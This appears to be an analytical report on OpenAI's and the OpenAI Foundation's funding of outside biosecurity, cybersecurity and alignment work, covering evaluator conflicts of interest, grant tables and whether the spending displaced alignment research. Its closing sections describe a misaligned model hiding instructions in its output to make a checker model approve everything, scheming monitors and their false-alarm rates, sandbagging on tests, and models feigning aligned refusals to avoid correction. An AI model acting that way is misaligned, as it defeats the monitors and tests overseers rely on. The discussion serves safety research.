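Teran's praise for OpenAI's biological safeguards came about a year before the grant, so the grant can't have paid for it. But OpenAI may prefer to fund groups that have praised it, or the grant may make the Nuclear Threat Initiative more reluctant to criticize OpenAI. There is no public evidence of either. A grant of this size is unlikely to matter much to an established nonprofit's budget, though a continuing relationship with OpenAI might.

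The project creates a possible conflict of interest because OpenAI is paying for the design of an information-sharing system that, if it works well, would sometimes spread bad news about OpenAI's models. Future readers should check whether the design lets outside experts report a problem without the developer's approval.

### Are government testers more independent?

CAISI and UK AISI don't take such grants or fees from OpenAI, so they have no payment to lose if they criticize its models. They can also publish results that are useful to both governments and competitors. In a British test, for example, GPT-5.5 ranked among the strongest models on cyber tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

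Both bodies still depend on OpenAI for access. Their agreements with it are voluntary, so OpenAI could give a harsh tester less time or a less useful version of the model. Kaufman considered the need to keep access by far the most worrying incentive for evaluators, ahead of any payment. Developers often allow only a short test because they want to release quickly, or they provide a model with its safeguards on, which hides what it could do if someone got past them. SecureBio asks for versions without safeguards but can't make developers provide them. It promises to tell readers when its access was inadequate.

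The British government also now receives support from OpenAI, which is helping to supply the AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab is separate from UK AISI, so this support doesn't directly pay the testers. But it gives ministers who want the lab to succeed a reason to stay on good terms with a company whose models UK AISI tests.

Evaluators also learn from a developer's staff, and a company can restrict what its staff may discuss. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information, and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating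 with METR, an outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was the job.

Kaufman would prefer that governments require outside evaluations, so that a developer could not shut out its critics. Official rules could also settle which payments and donations an evaluator may accept, and when someone with a conflict of interest must step aside. Such rules may become more necessary because the OpenAI Foundation also plans to fund independent evaluations, according to its *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*.

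Even if developers were required to give evaluators access, someone would still have to pay for the work. Developers could pay into a shared fund and let an independent body choose the evaluators, which would make it harder for any one company to reward a favorable report. The Active Site trial was partway to this arrangement, since its funders had an advisory role but no control. Whoever set up a shared fund would need to decide whether to allow developers even an advisory role.

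## Did the risk categories decide which outside work was supported?

OpenAI's risk categories seem to have affected when it expanded its support and who could use its strongest models, but they don't explain its choice of fields well. OpenAI started helping cyber defenders before it had a framework. It tracks AI self-improvement but has made only one small known grant on it, and it has funded research on mental health and teenagers, which it doesn't track. Whether defenders can use OpenAI's models explains the choice better. They can in biology and cybersecurity, where the company has mostly given access to its models.

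### What did OpenAI and the Foundation commit?

The table lists the main commitments in biology and cybersecurity, with some from other fields for comparison, but leaves out grants for alignment research. The AI Safety Fund, one of the entries, pays for research on the safety of advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies supported the fund, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

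| Date | Category | Who pays | Form | Published amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Cybersecurity | OpenAI | Grants in cash or credits | $1 million fund |
| Late 2023 | AI safety in general | Four AI companies and several philanthropies | Joint research fund | Over $10 million in total |
| July 2024 | Biology | Los Alamos; OpenAI gave model access and advice | Laboratory study | None |
| July 2025 | Biology | OpenAI | Summit | None |
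| October 2025 | Biology | OpenAI Startup Fund and other investors | Shares in Valthos | $30 million for the whole round |
| November 2025 | Biology | OpenAI and other investors | Shares in Red Queen Bio | $15 million for the whole round |
| December 2025 | Mental health (not tracked) | OpenAI | Research grants | Up to $2 million |
| February 2026 | Cybersecurity | OpenAI | API credits | $10 million |
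| May 2026 | Biology | OpenAI | Sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind | None |
| By September 2026 | Cybersecurity | OpenAI | Credits, access and help after attacks on water systems | Up to $1 million |
| August 2026 | Economic and social policy, including one project each on biology and self-improvement | OpenAI | Grants and API credits | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits |
| August 2026 | Biology | OpenAI Foundation | Grant to SecureBio | $17.2 million |
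| September 2026 | Cybersecurity | OpenAI | Subsidized access, training and support | $1 billion |
| September 2026 | Teenagers' development (not tracked) | OpenAI | Research grants | $5 million |
| October 2026 | Biology | OpenAI | Computing, credits and model access for the UK AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million |

Adding these amounts together would be misleading because they measure different things. Ignoring lost sales, credits cost OpenAI roughly:

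cost to OpenAI = face value × share used × (computing cost / list price)

If recipients use half of a $1 billion pledge, and computing costs OpenAI 40% of the list price, the pledge costs the company $200 million. Both percentages are invented, since OpenAI has published neither. The credits may also be worth less to recipients than their list price. A water utility that gets $100,000 in credits but would have paid only $20,000 for the same service has gained $20,000.

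The figures for Valthos and Red Queen Bio include every investor's money, and the amount OpenAI contributed is unknown. OpenAI also received equity in return, which it would not for a cash grant. Several figures in the table are upper limits, so the final spending may be lower.

The $1 billion cybersecurity pledge makes up more than 90% of all the dollar figures combined, so the total mostly reflects OpenAI's prices and how much it hoped defenders would use its products.

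Comparing similar kinds of support makes more sense. Among the programs in the table that OpenAI funds alone, the largest grant pledge is $5 million for research on teenagers. The company, not the Foundation, pays for it, according to OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026). By this measure, a subject outside the tracked risk categories ranks above both biology and cybersecurity.

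### Did the categories come first?

OpenAI opened its cybersecurity grants six months before it published the first framework, so the framework's risk categories can't have prompted the grants. Worries that OpenAI already had may have led to both the grants and the framework. The AI Safety Fund and the framework both date from late 2023, so their timing doesn't show whether one influenced the other.

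All the later programs could have resulted from the categories, but the case is stronger for some than for others.

#### Biology

The Los Alamos study is directly connected to the framework because it tried to measure the kind of help that OpenAI's biology rating depends on. When OpenAI announced the study in July 2024, it wrote that the work would follow the Preparedness Framework. But it also cited a White House order to the national laboratories and the safety commitments that AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul that year, and any of these three could have been reason enough for OpenAI to support the study.

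The evidence that the risk categories decided which programs OpenAI supported in 2025 is mostly timing. OpenAI announced the summit, its plans for vetted access and its support for startups in the same June 2025 post in which it predicted a High rating.

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that the framework had "guided us through other capability transitions" and gave June 2025 as its example. The steps it listed were stronger safeguards, more testing, work with external experts and tighter security. It didn't mention the summit, vetted access or startups. OpenAI's account is therefore stronger evidence that the categories were linked to its testing partnerships than to its wider support for biodefense.

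In the June 2025 post, OpenAI gave a different reason to strengthen defenses outside its own models: other organizations might not take the same precautions. The framework rates only OpenAI's models. But if those models are close to High, other developers' models will probably reach it too, so OpenAI could have used its ratings as an early warning for society.

The framework's wording doesn't explain when OpenAI supported outside work in biology. In the framework, OpenAI promised to contribute to pandemic preparedness once a model reached the Critical level, but it hosted the summit and invested in startups when its models were only at or near High.

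#### Cybersecurity

The dates of OpenAI's risk ratings and its outside support match most closely in cybersecurity. On 5 February 2026, the day OpenAI first treated a model as High, it committed the $10 million in API credits, according to an OpenAI update reproduced in Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*. On 10 August, three days after saying it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, it expanded defenders' access through Daybreak. On 3 September, two days after confirming the Critical rating, it pledged the $1 billion. OpenAI is unlikely to have planned that program in two days, but it had known for almost four weeks that Astra might be rated Critical.

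A High rating can also lead directly to a trusted access program, in which OpenAI vets defenders, because the safeguards the rating requires block some legitimate security work. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI lists "trust-based access" as one of three kinds of safeguard against malicious users, alongside refusals and monitoring.

The risk categories don't explain why OpenAI subsidizes defenders, because the company could have vetted them and charged full price. The closest thing to a reason in the framework is its promise to contribute to cyberdefense tools when a model reaches High. In the post that confirmed Astra's rating, OpenAI also called helping defenders "a central pillar of our safety approach".

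The matching dates are weaker evidence than they look, because when OpenAI builds a model strong enough to cross a threshold, it also has a new product to sell. A company that cared only about sales might announce discounts and partnerships at the same time.

### Why biology and cybersecurity?

If the categories decided where support went, OpenAI should have supported outside work only on the risks it tracked. The April 2025 revision allows a rough test, because OpenAI made self-improvement a separate category, dropped persuasion, and moved nuclear and radiological risks to its list for further research. Support for outside work on self-improvement should then have grown, and support for work on persuasion and on nuclear and radiological risks should have shrunk.

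#### AI self-improvement

OpenAI has no program on self-improvement that compares with Daybreak or Rosalind Biodefense. The closest is a grant it made to the Institute for Security and Technology 16 months after the revision. The institute will define measurable signs that an AI system is modifying itself without control, create a shared way for laboratories to classify such incidents, and set out when companies and governments should respond. The grant comes from the same round of 14 as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's. OpenAI traced that round to its April 2026 paper on industrial policy, not to the framework.

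One possible explanation is that OpenAI's models had not reached the High threshold in self-improvement. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.6 system card that none of the three models had. But OpenAI had not waited for a High rating in other categories. It opened the cybersecurity grants 32 months before its first High rating in cybersecurity, and announced the Los Alamos study a year before its first in biology.

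The framework is some evidence that the categories mattered. In it, OpenAI promises to contribute to outside defenses against cyber and biological risk but makes no such promise for self-improvement, which matches where the support went. However, OpenAI wrote those promises after it had started the cybersecurity grants and the work with Los Alamos, so it may have been describing what it was already doing.

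#### Persuasion and nuclear risk

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category for 16 months. When it explained why it was dropping the category, it cited outside work such as its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording where digital content came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. It mentioned no grants in that explanation. It also argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, which seems like a reason to support more outside work.

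Nuclear risk is harder to judge because OpenAI could have a program that outsiders don't know about. OpenAI moved nuclear risk off its tracked list partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. It still planned to research nuclear risks and consult US national security officials, but it doesn't appear to have announced a public grant program for this work.

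#### The other research categories

OpenAI's list for further research also covers models that work for long periods without direction, copy themselves, hide their abilities during tests, or undermine their safeguards. OpenAI promised to study these behaviors with external experts, possibly through partnerships. The program that best fits this promise may be the Safety Fellowship for outside researchers, which OpenAI (2026) announced in April. The fellowship's priorities include the oversight of AI agents. OpenAI's alignment grants also cover some of these topics.

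#### Support without a category

OpenAI has also paid for outside work on risks that it has never tracked in its framework. In December 2025 it offered up to $2 million for studies of AI and mental health, and it received more than 1,000 entries, according to OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025). In June 2026 it launched a program for outside research on AI's economic effects (OpenAI, 2026).

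The four areas in the OpenAI Foundation's AI Resilience program are also a mixture of some that match tracked categories (biology and cybersecurity) and some that do not (young people and the safety of AI models). Zaremba attributed the choice to the size of the near-term risks and the chance to make an immediate difference, and did not mention the company's framework.

#### What biology and cybersecurity have in common

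Ease of measurement is one of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a risk, but it does less to explain which risks get outside support. Self-improvement also met that criterion, yet OpenAI funded research on how chatbots affect teenagers, which is hard to measure.

The way OpenAI measures self-improvement may still have discouraged partnerships. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. An outside group could not test this without seeing how OpenAI's staff work. By contrast, Los Alamos could test biology in its own laboratory, and security companies can test hacking skills on their own computers.

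Biology and cybersecurity also have many outside experts who were working on these dangers before modern AI, so OpenAI could turn to national laboratories, biosecurity nonprofits and a large security industry. But many of the people who know most about automating AI research work for OpenAI or its competitors, and a company is unlikely to want to share its methods with competitors.

Government interest is a weaker explanation, because governments care a great deal about nuclear weapons, yet OpenAI has no visible program in that area. This objection would fail if OpenAI's nuclear work were classified.

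The best explanation is that OpenAI's models are useful for defense in these two fields. A model that finds flaws can help a utility repair its software, and one that understands proteins can help a laboratory design an antibody. In self-improvement, the obvious use of a model is to speed up AI research, which is itself the danger. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it expected some of AI's greatest benefits to come from capabilities in the tracked categories, and it presented early work on safeguards as a way to "safely unlock the benefits."

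This would also explain why most of the support in biology and cybersecurity is access to models or credits for them, while the mental health and teen programs offer research grants. The pattern is based on only a few programs, and the investments in biosecurity startups don't fit it neatly, but it explains more of the table than the tracked categories do.

### What else could have caused the support?

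#### Federal direction

OpenAI evidently had its own reasons to work with the government. The White House order of October 2023 could explain why the company began working with Los Alamos, but it was evidently not the main cause, because the work continued after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Los Alamos finished the study, and OpenAI looked for more work of this kind. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in June 2025 that the company wanted to expand its work with the laboratories and the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*. Lehane also argued that stronger models made it important for the United States to lead the construction of AI infrastructure around the world.

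The order also can't explain the cybersecurity grants, which came before it, or investments in private startups.

#### Competitors

Several of OpenAI's programs resemble its competitors' and appeared at about the same time, as we would expect if OpenAI were responding to them. Anthropic announced extra biological precautions with Claude 4 in May 2025, a month before OpenAI's announcement on biology. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described Daybreak as taking direct aim at Anthropic's Mythos, a model with tightly restricted access. Both companies are also supplying the British biosecurity lab.

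The companies saw similar abilities emerge in their models and had similar policies for dealing with them, so they could have started similar programs without copying one another. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 framework that its five criteria were influenced by Meta's framework and that its new reports paralleled Anthropic's. The effects of competition and of the risk categories are therefore hard to separate, because competitors may have influenced the programs by influencing the categories.

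#### New laws

Laws on frontier AI explain little of the outside support. California's law took effect in January 2026, after OpenAI had opened its cybersecurity grants, worked with Los Alamos, hosted the summit and invested in both startups. The companion policy that OpenAI wrote to comply with the California and European rules also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. If the rules had prompted the support, OpenAI would probably have created similar programs for those risks, but it has announced nothing on manipulation comparable to Daybreak.

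Pressure from lawmakers is a more plausible influence on the research about teenagers, because OpenAI wants those studies to help answer questions facing policymakers and regulators.

#### Public incidents

OpenAI's clearest response to an incident was the help it offered after the attacks on US water systems. It later described the $1 billion program as building on that support.

The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 may also have influenced the larger pledge, but Astra's possible Critical rating came only weeks later. On 18 August, OpenAI said both were reasons for tightening its own safeguards. It told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Those statements were about OpenAI's internal safety, so they don't show why it offered defenders $1 billion.

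Incidents can't explain the whole program, because OpenAI had been funding cyber defenders for three years before the breach, and it invested in biodefense even though there had been no known AI-assisted biological attack.

#### Commercial interest

A company that wanted new customers would choose fields where its product is useful, give away access more readily than cash, and work with businesses that could bring in more users. OpenAI has done all of this in cybersecurity. When it committed the $10 million in credits, it also changed the purpose of the grant program to "large-scale deployment of our models". On the day of the $1 billion pledge, it announced more than 35 products and services from partners that use Daybreak's models. In *Build the future of cyber defense with OpenAI*, its page for these partners, OpenAI invites them to combine its models with their own products and "customer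 relationships".

Concern for safety could have led OpenAI to many of the same choices. If its models are among the best tools for finding flaws, giving them to a utility helps protect the utility as well as OpenAI's sales. Jason Kwon gave a similar reason for the investment in Red Queen Bio, telling Seetharaman that OpenAI wanted to make the whole ecosystem more resilient.

Commercial interest explains the research grants less convincingly, though it may still have played a part. OpenAI may favor studies of teenagers that involve ChatGPT, and it wants the results to inform its products. The grant to SecureBio is harder to explain this way, because faster outbreak detection would be useful even if nobody at SecureBio used an OpenAI model. But that money came from the Foundation, so it is weak evidence about what the company would fund.

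## Did this support displace outside research on alignment?

Public records don't show that OpenAI's work on biology and cybersecurity took money away from outside alignment research. Before 2026 the company spent little cash on either field, and most of what it has offered since is access to its own models. But OpenAI appears to have started no new program dedicated to outside alignment research for about two years after its first round of alignment grants. The OpenAI Foundation has since named a recipient for $17.2 million in biology funding but has not named any recipients in alignment.

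### What would count as displacement?

Displacement here means alignment research that OpenAI would have funded if it had not supported biology and cybersecurity. Let A₀ be what it would have given to outside alignment research in that case, and A₁ what it did give. Then:

displaced funding = A₀ − A₁

A small A₁ proves nothing by itself, because OpenAI might have given just as little to alignment either way.

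Outside alignment research may lose less money than OpenAI displaced, because other funders may replace some of it. If they replace a share r, the research loses only (A₀ − A₁) × (1 − r). For example, if OpenAI withheld $4 million and others replaced three-quarters of it, researchers would be $1 million short. Some funders are large enough to do this. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. That grant is more than twice the total OpenAI has publicly pledged to programs devoted to outside alignment research.

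The best evidence of displacement would be a budget that cut alignment funding to increase funding for biology or cybersecurity. Other evidence would be staff moving from alignment grants to biology or cybersecurity grants, or a call for alignment proposals closing when one of those programs needed its money. OpenAI does not appear to publish a safety budget divided by field. The closest substitute that outsiders can check is the nonprofit's tax returns, which list its larger grants.

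### The Superalignment grants

OpenAI opened Superalignment Fast Grants, its main program for outside alignment research, in December 2023, the same month it published the first Preparedness Framework. The program offered $10 million in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could get a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment.

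The program addressed a weakness in how developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The method works only if people can recognize a good answer. OpenAI's example was a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which nobody could reliably check for danger.

OpenAI was particularly interested in three approaches. Research on weak-to-strong generalization tests whether a strong model can learn the right behavior from a weaker supervisor that makes mistakes. Interpretability research examines a model's internal workings, perhaps to build a lie detector for AI. Scalable oversight uses AI systems to help people evaluate the output of other AI systems.

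A second call that month covered "agentic" AI systems, which pursue complex goals with limited supervision, according to UMBC's *OpenAI research grants* (2023). Applications for the Superalignment grants closed on 18 February 2024.

#### Who got the money?

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists 14 Superalignment awards to 13 institutions, totaling $4,927,000. Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley received $950,000 each, Stanford $524,000, Harvard $518,000 and Princeton $420,000. The smallest award, to the University of Michigan, was $102,000. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, was the only recipient outside a university.

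The alignment grants averaged about $352,000, roughly ten times the highest possible average for OpenAI's early cybersecurity grants. They made up 65% of the nonprofit's grants in 2024. The nonprofit also gave $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety and $1 million to the AI Safety Fund, which supports work in several fields, including biology and cybersecurity. None of the other listed grants were for biology or cybersecurity, so alignment received far more than either.

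The return accounts for only about half of the promised $10 million. The nonprofit reported no grants above $5,000 to individuals or foreign organizations, so any such awards came from another source. Cornell and the University of Pennsylvania each received exactly $150,000, the value of one fellowship, so the nonprofit may have paid some students through their universities. The company may have paid the rest directly, or OpenAI may not have awarded it.

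It is also unclear how much of this was OpenAI's own money. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 shows that contributions to the nonprofit rose from $1,611 to $5,023,159 in a year. That increase would fit a gift from Schmidt covering half the program, although public versions of these returns usually omit donors' names. If the money did come from Schmidt, that gift alone could have covered every Superalignment award on the 2024 list.

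#### Why did the grants stop?

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Both had contributed to the grant announcement. Leike complained publicly that OpenAI had prioritized products over safety and that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI does not appear to have opened a second round of grants.

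OpenAI announced its work with Los Alamos two months later and renewed its cybersecurity grants the following March. The timing looks suspicious, but those programs could not have used up much grant money, because Los Alamos paid for its own study and the whole cybersecurity fund was originally $1 million. The alignment grants more likely lapsed because OpenAI lost the people behind them, and Leike blamed the team's problems on products.

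OpenAI continued alignment research inside the company. The 2024 return mentions "deliberative alignment", a method that teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them. In the same return, the nonprofit dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, and Fortune (2026) reported concern that OpenAI would give safety less emphasis. The change is weak evidence about grants, because that return also records the nonprofit's Superalignment awards.

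Community groups, rather than biology or cybersecurity projects, received nearly all of the nonprofit's grant money in 2025. It awarded about $41 million that year, of which $40.5 million went to 208 groups for purposes such as job training and mental health support for veterans, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). That left roughly half a million dollars for everything else, including alignment.

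### What has OpenAI funded since?

The table shows the known support for outside alignment research, along with broader safety programs that include some.

| Date | Program | Contribution from OpenAI or the Foundation | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million announced, with Schmidt; $4.9 million on the 2024 tax return | Alignment |
| 2024 | AI Safety Fund | $1 million on the 2024 tax return | Biology, cybersecurity, AI agents and other safety topics |
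| February 2026 | The Alignment Project | $7.5 million | Alignment |
| April 2026 | Safety Fellowship | No published total | Oversight of AI agents, severe misuse and other safety topics |
| October 2026 | Agreement with NASK in Poland | No published amount | Testing models and strengthening safeguards |
| 2026 | The Foundation's work on model safety | No published amount | Independent testing, standards and basic research |

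#### A fund with a fixed budget

The AI Safety Fund is the clearest case in which support for one field could reduce support for another, because it has a limited pool of money. It gave over $5 million to a later group of 11 grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals. Judging by the titles and recipients that the Frontier Model Forum published, about seven of the projects concern biology or cybersecurity. Two others are close to alignment. Apollo Research is building monitors for "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, and the Institute for Decentralized AI is studying how to oversee networks of AI agents.

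The fund had a fixed budget, so each biology grant left less money for alignment projects. This was a deliberate choice, since the fund had specifically asked for proposals on biosecurity and cybersecurity. But OpenAI was only one of the fund's backers, and nobody has published a list of the alignment proposals the fund turned down.

#### The Alignment Project

OpenAI returned to dedicated alignment funding in February 2026, when it announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that UK AISI had created. It reasoned that no single organization can make advanced AI safe, so researchers outside the leading laboratories should pursue their own ideas. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told Computer Weekly that the hardest problems need independent teams that test different assumptions.

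The contribution was £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund's £27 million, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, and the organizers planned a second round for the summer. The UK AI Security Institute also lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes among the backers.

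DIGIT questioned how seriously the backers took the effort, calling £27 million a rounding error beside the trillions going into AI development. A closer comparison is OpenAI's £100 million for the British AI Biosecurity Lab, announced eight months later, which is about 18 times what OpenAI gave the Alignment Project. However, the lab is getting computing, credits and model access at values OpenAI sets, while the Alignment Project got a grant that researchers can spend on salaries, so the gap in what OpenAI gave up is probably much smaller.

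#### The fellowship and the Polish agreement

The Safety Fellowship is hard to classify because it covers both alignment and misuse. Its priorities include "agentic oversight" and "high-severity misuse domains", according to THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026). If most fellows work on misuse, the program adds little to alignment research.

CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber response team, gained access to OpenAI's models through Daybreak in July 2026. It used them to help find six vulnerabilities in MikroTik router software, all of which now have fixes. Three months later, OpenAI signed a research agreement with NASK, the state institute that runs CERT Polska and Poland's AI safety institute (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI signs AI safety research deal with Poland’s NASK institute*). The partners will test advanced models, look for weaknesses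 and improve safeguards. The earlier cybersecurity work may have made this wider safety research easier to arrange, but neither side has announced specific alignment projects.

### The Foundation's work on model safety

The OpenAI Foundation could fund far more alignment research than OpenAI has so far. It had about $14 million at the start of 2025 and, by the end of the year, held shares and related rights worth about $167 billion, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

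The OpenAI Foundation's AI Resilience program includes a strand called AI model safety. When the Foundation introduced it in March 2026, it promised to support independent testing, stronger industry standards, and basic research on preventing or detecting safety problems. In June, Zaremba added to that list public infrastructure for checking that companies deploy models safely, and further advances in alignment science. He acknowledged that AI companies already invest heavily in model safety but argued that the field also needs independent institutions.

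The OpenAI Foundation does not appear to have named anyone who has received money from this strand. In August, it gave examples of its work so far, which included detecting biological threats but not alignment. On 1 October, the news items on its home page covered health data, farming, voice technology, civil society and the appointment of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its board, but no grants for model safety.

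The Foundation may have made grants that it has not announced. By December it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The named grants account for only part of that money.

### Displacement, new money or a new label?

The Foundation's biology grants appear to be mostly new money. The $17.2 million for SecureBio is more than the nonprofit had on hand at the start of 2025, and OpenAI's restructuring made grants of that size possible. The grant equals about 0.01% of the Foundation's assets at the end of 2025, so it hardly limits what the Foundation can give to alignment.

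The Foundation has limited staff. In August it described its team as "still small" and was hiring for more than 20 roles, including a chief of staff for AI Resilience. If the same few people have to find, check and manage every grant, time spent on biology could delay alignment grants even when there is plenty of money. This is the most plausible form of displacement at the Foundation, but no public evidence shows that it has happened. SecureBio's grant may simply have been quicker to approve because SecureBio already had a laboratory and a plan ready to expand.

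Most of the company's support fits a different explanation, that OpenAI labeled as safety work what it would have done anyway. It would probably have offered security companies access to its models for commercial reasons, and it needed biology tests to decide what it could release. GPT-Rosalind began as a product for drug companies. If so, the money came from product and testing budgets and was never available for alignment grants. The support then displaced little alignment research, but the public may overestimate how much extra safety work OpenAI has paid for.

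Credits are also hard to move from cyber defense to alignment research. A utility can use Daybreak to check its software without seeing how the model works inside, but an alignment researcher who wants to examine a model's internal calculations, or change how it learns, needs access to the model itself. Credits can pay for experiments on a model's behavior, but $1 billion in credits would fund less than $1 billion of alignment research.

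This explanation works less well for the early cybersecurity grants. Berkeley's work on defenses was real research, and OpenAI could have spent the same money on interpretability. But the grants were small, and the company launched a much larger alignment program six months after the cybersecurity program began.

The evidence suggests that the Foundation provided new money and the company relabeled existing support, while the AI Safety Fund may have displaced some alignment research. This does not show that OpenAI gives alignment enough support, because a company can neglect a field without diverting that field's budget to another.

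### Is alignment "only one part of the puzzle"?

Even if this support did not displace outside alignment research, the Foundation still has to decide how to divide its future funding. Zaremba wrote that the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment. The Foundation now considers alignment critical but "only one part of the puzzle".

One argument for this view is that a model that reliably does what its user wants will also do what a malicious user wants, unless something else stops it. OpenAI also can't align other developers' models, including those that anyone can download and modify. Faster outbreak detection and more secure software provide some protection whichever model an attacker uses, even if alignment fails.

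There may also be more to gain outside alignment, since AI companies have their own reasons to spend on it. What matters for a funder is how much the next grant would achieve, and that depends on more than the size of the problem. Suppose misalignment makes up 60% of the total risk from AI and misuse makes up 40%. If another $10 million would cut the first by 1% and the second by 2%, the reductions in total risk are:

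misalignment: 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.6%

misuse: 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.8%

The money would do more good if spent on preventing misuse, although misalignment is the larger risk. These numbers are invented, and a small change in them would reverse the conclusion.

The first argument against is that the Foundation's own comparison may not hold for AI. Zaremba likened AI to fire and electricity, which became safer as societies added fire departments, circuit breakers and building codes. Those protections improved through repeated accidents, and neither hazard tries to get around them. A capable AI system with the wrong goals might look for gaps in the defenses or behave well until it could no longer be stopped.

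In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) cited the "continued difficulty of alignment" and warned of a meaningful risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One reason is that AI systems may soon be able to do AI research, which would speed up improvements in their successors. OpenAI has predicted that they could fully do so within 18 months, while Christiano thinks it could take several months to several years. If control is lost permanently, society would have no chance to learn from the accident.

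Christiano's statement is about the AI industry and does not criticize the OpenAI Foundation's grants. But it is relevant to the grants because the Foundation also appointed Christiano to its Safety and Security Committee and as a nonvoting observer on the company's board.

The defenses may also depend on alignment. OpenAI wants AI agents to find and repair flaws in the software behind water systems and power grids. If those agents had goals of their own, they could leave a flaw in place or add a new one.

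Zaremba is right that alignment alone would not be enough, but that doesn't settle how much alignment research the Foundation should fund. The arguments about irreversible failure and dependence on AI defenders are good reasons to fund a substantial amount, and to do it soon, because research started after such systems arrive may come too late.

### What carries over to alignment?

Some of the biology and cybersecurity work is useful for alignment even though OpenAI paid for it under another heading.

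Berkeley's defenses against prompt injection are one example. Developers increasingly use one AI model to check another's work. A misaligned model could hide an instruction in its output telling the checker to approve everything, much as a job applicant could hide one in a résumé. A checker that treats everything it reads as data rather than as instructions would be less likely to follow it. The same defense could make it harder for one compromised agent to take over others through its messages.

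Outside testing for biological and cyber risk can also make alignment testing easier to arrange. Before an evaluator can test an unreleased model, the developer has to agree on secure access, confidentiality, publication rights, and which safeguards to turn off. Once the two sides have settled these terms for biology or hacking, they can reuse much of the arrangement to test for deception. UK AISI attacked the biological safeguards on ChatGPT agent, and its Alignment Project now distributes OpenAI's money to alignment researchers. But a week of access may be enough to measure a model's knowledge and still be too short to catch behavior that occurs once in a million actions.

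The structure used to monitor for misuse could also catch misalignment. For example, a two-stage monitor like the one on ChatGPT agent could screen an agent's actions for attempts to disable logging or steal passwords. The harder problem is that serious misbehavior may be very rare.

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 84% of harmful actions, about the rate OpenAI reported for its second biology monitor on a hard test. Suppose it also wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions. The share of its warnings that are real would be:

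(0.84 × 0.0001) / (0.84 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0083

Only about one warning in 120 would be genuine, so a company needs a second check before it involves people. OpenAI has had to build systems like this for biology and hacking, and what it learned about false alarms should be useful for misalignment too. Apollo's project for the AI Safety Fund applies monitoring directly to scheming. Its "black box" monitors judge a model by what it writes and does, without looking inside it.

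Evaluators also need elicitation, meaning ways to draw out a model's full ability. They may remove its refusals, give it better tools or let it try many times. These methods could help reveal a model that deliberately does badly on a test to appear less dangerous. If a model's score jumps after brief extra training on a task, it may have had the skill all along. AI Lab Watch considered OpenAI's elicitation in the ChatGPT agent tests "dubious". If that is right, the results would be a poor guide to either misuse or misalignment.

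### What does it not reach?

Better tests of dangerous knowledge don't show what a model is trying to do. Two models could score the same on virology questions and refuse the same dangerous requests for different reasons. One might refuse because its training gave it the aims its developers intended, while the other has different aims and has learned that refusing avoids correction. A biosecurity tester would give both the same report, but only the first would be safe to leave unsupervised.

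Telling the two models apart calls for the kind of research the Superalignment grants supported. Interpretability research might reveal that the second model represents its situation differently. Work on weak-to-strong generalization might show how to train a model that keeps the intended aims when its supervisors can no longer check its work. Stronger DNA screening or faster software repair would limit some of the damage such a model could do but would not correct its goals.

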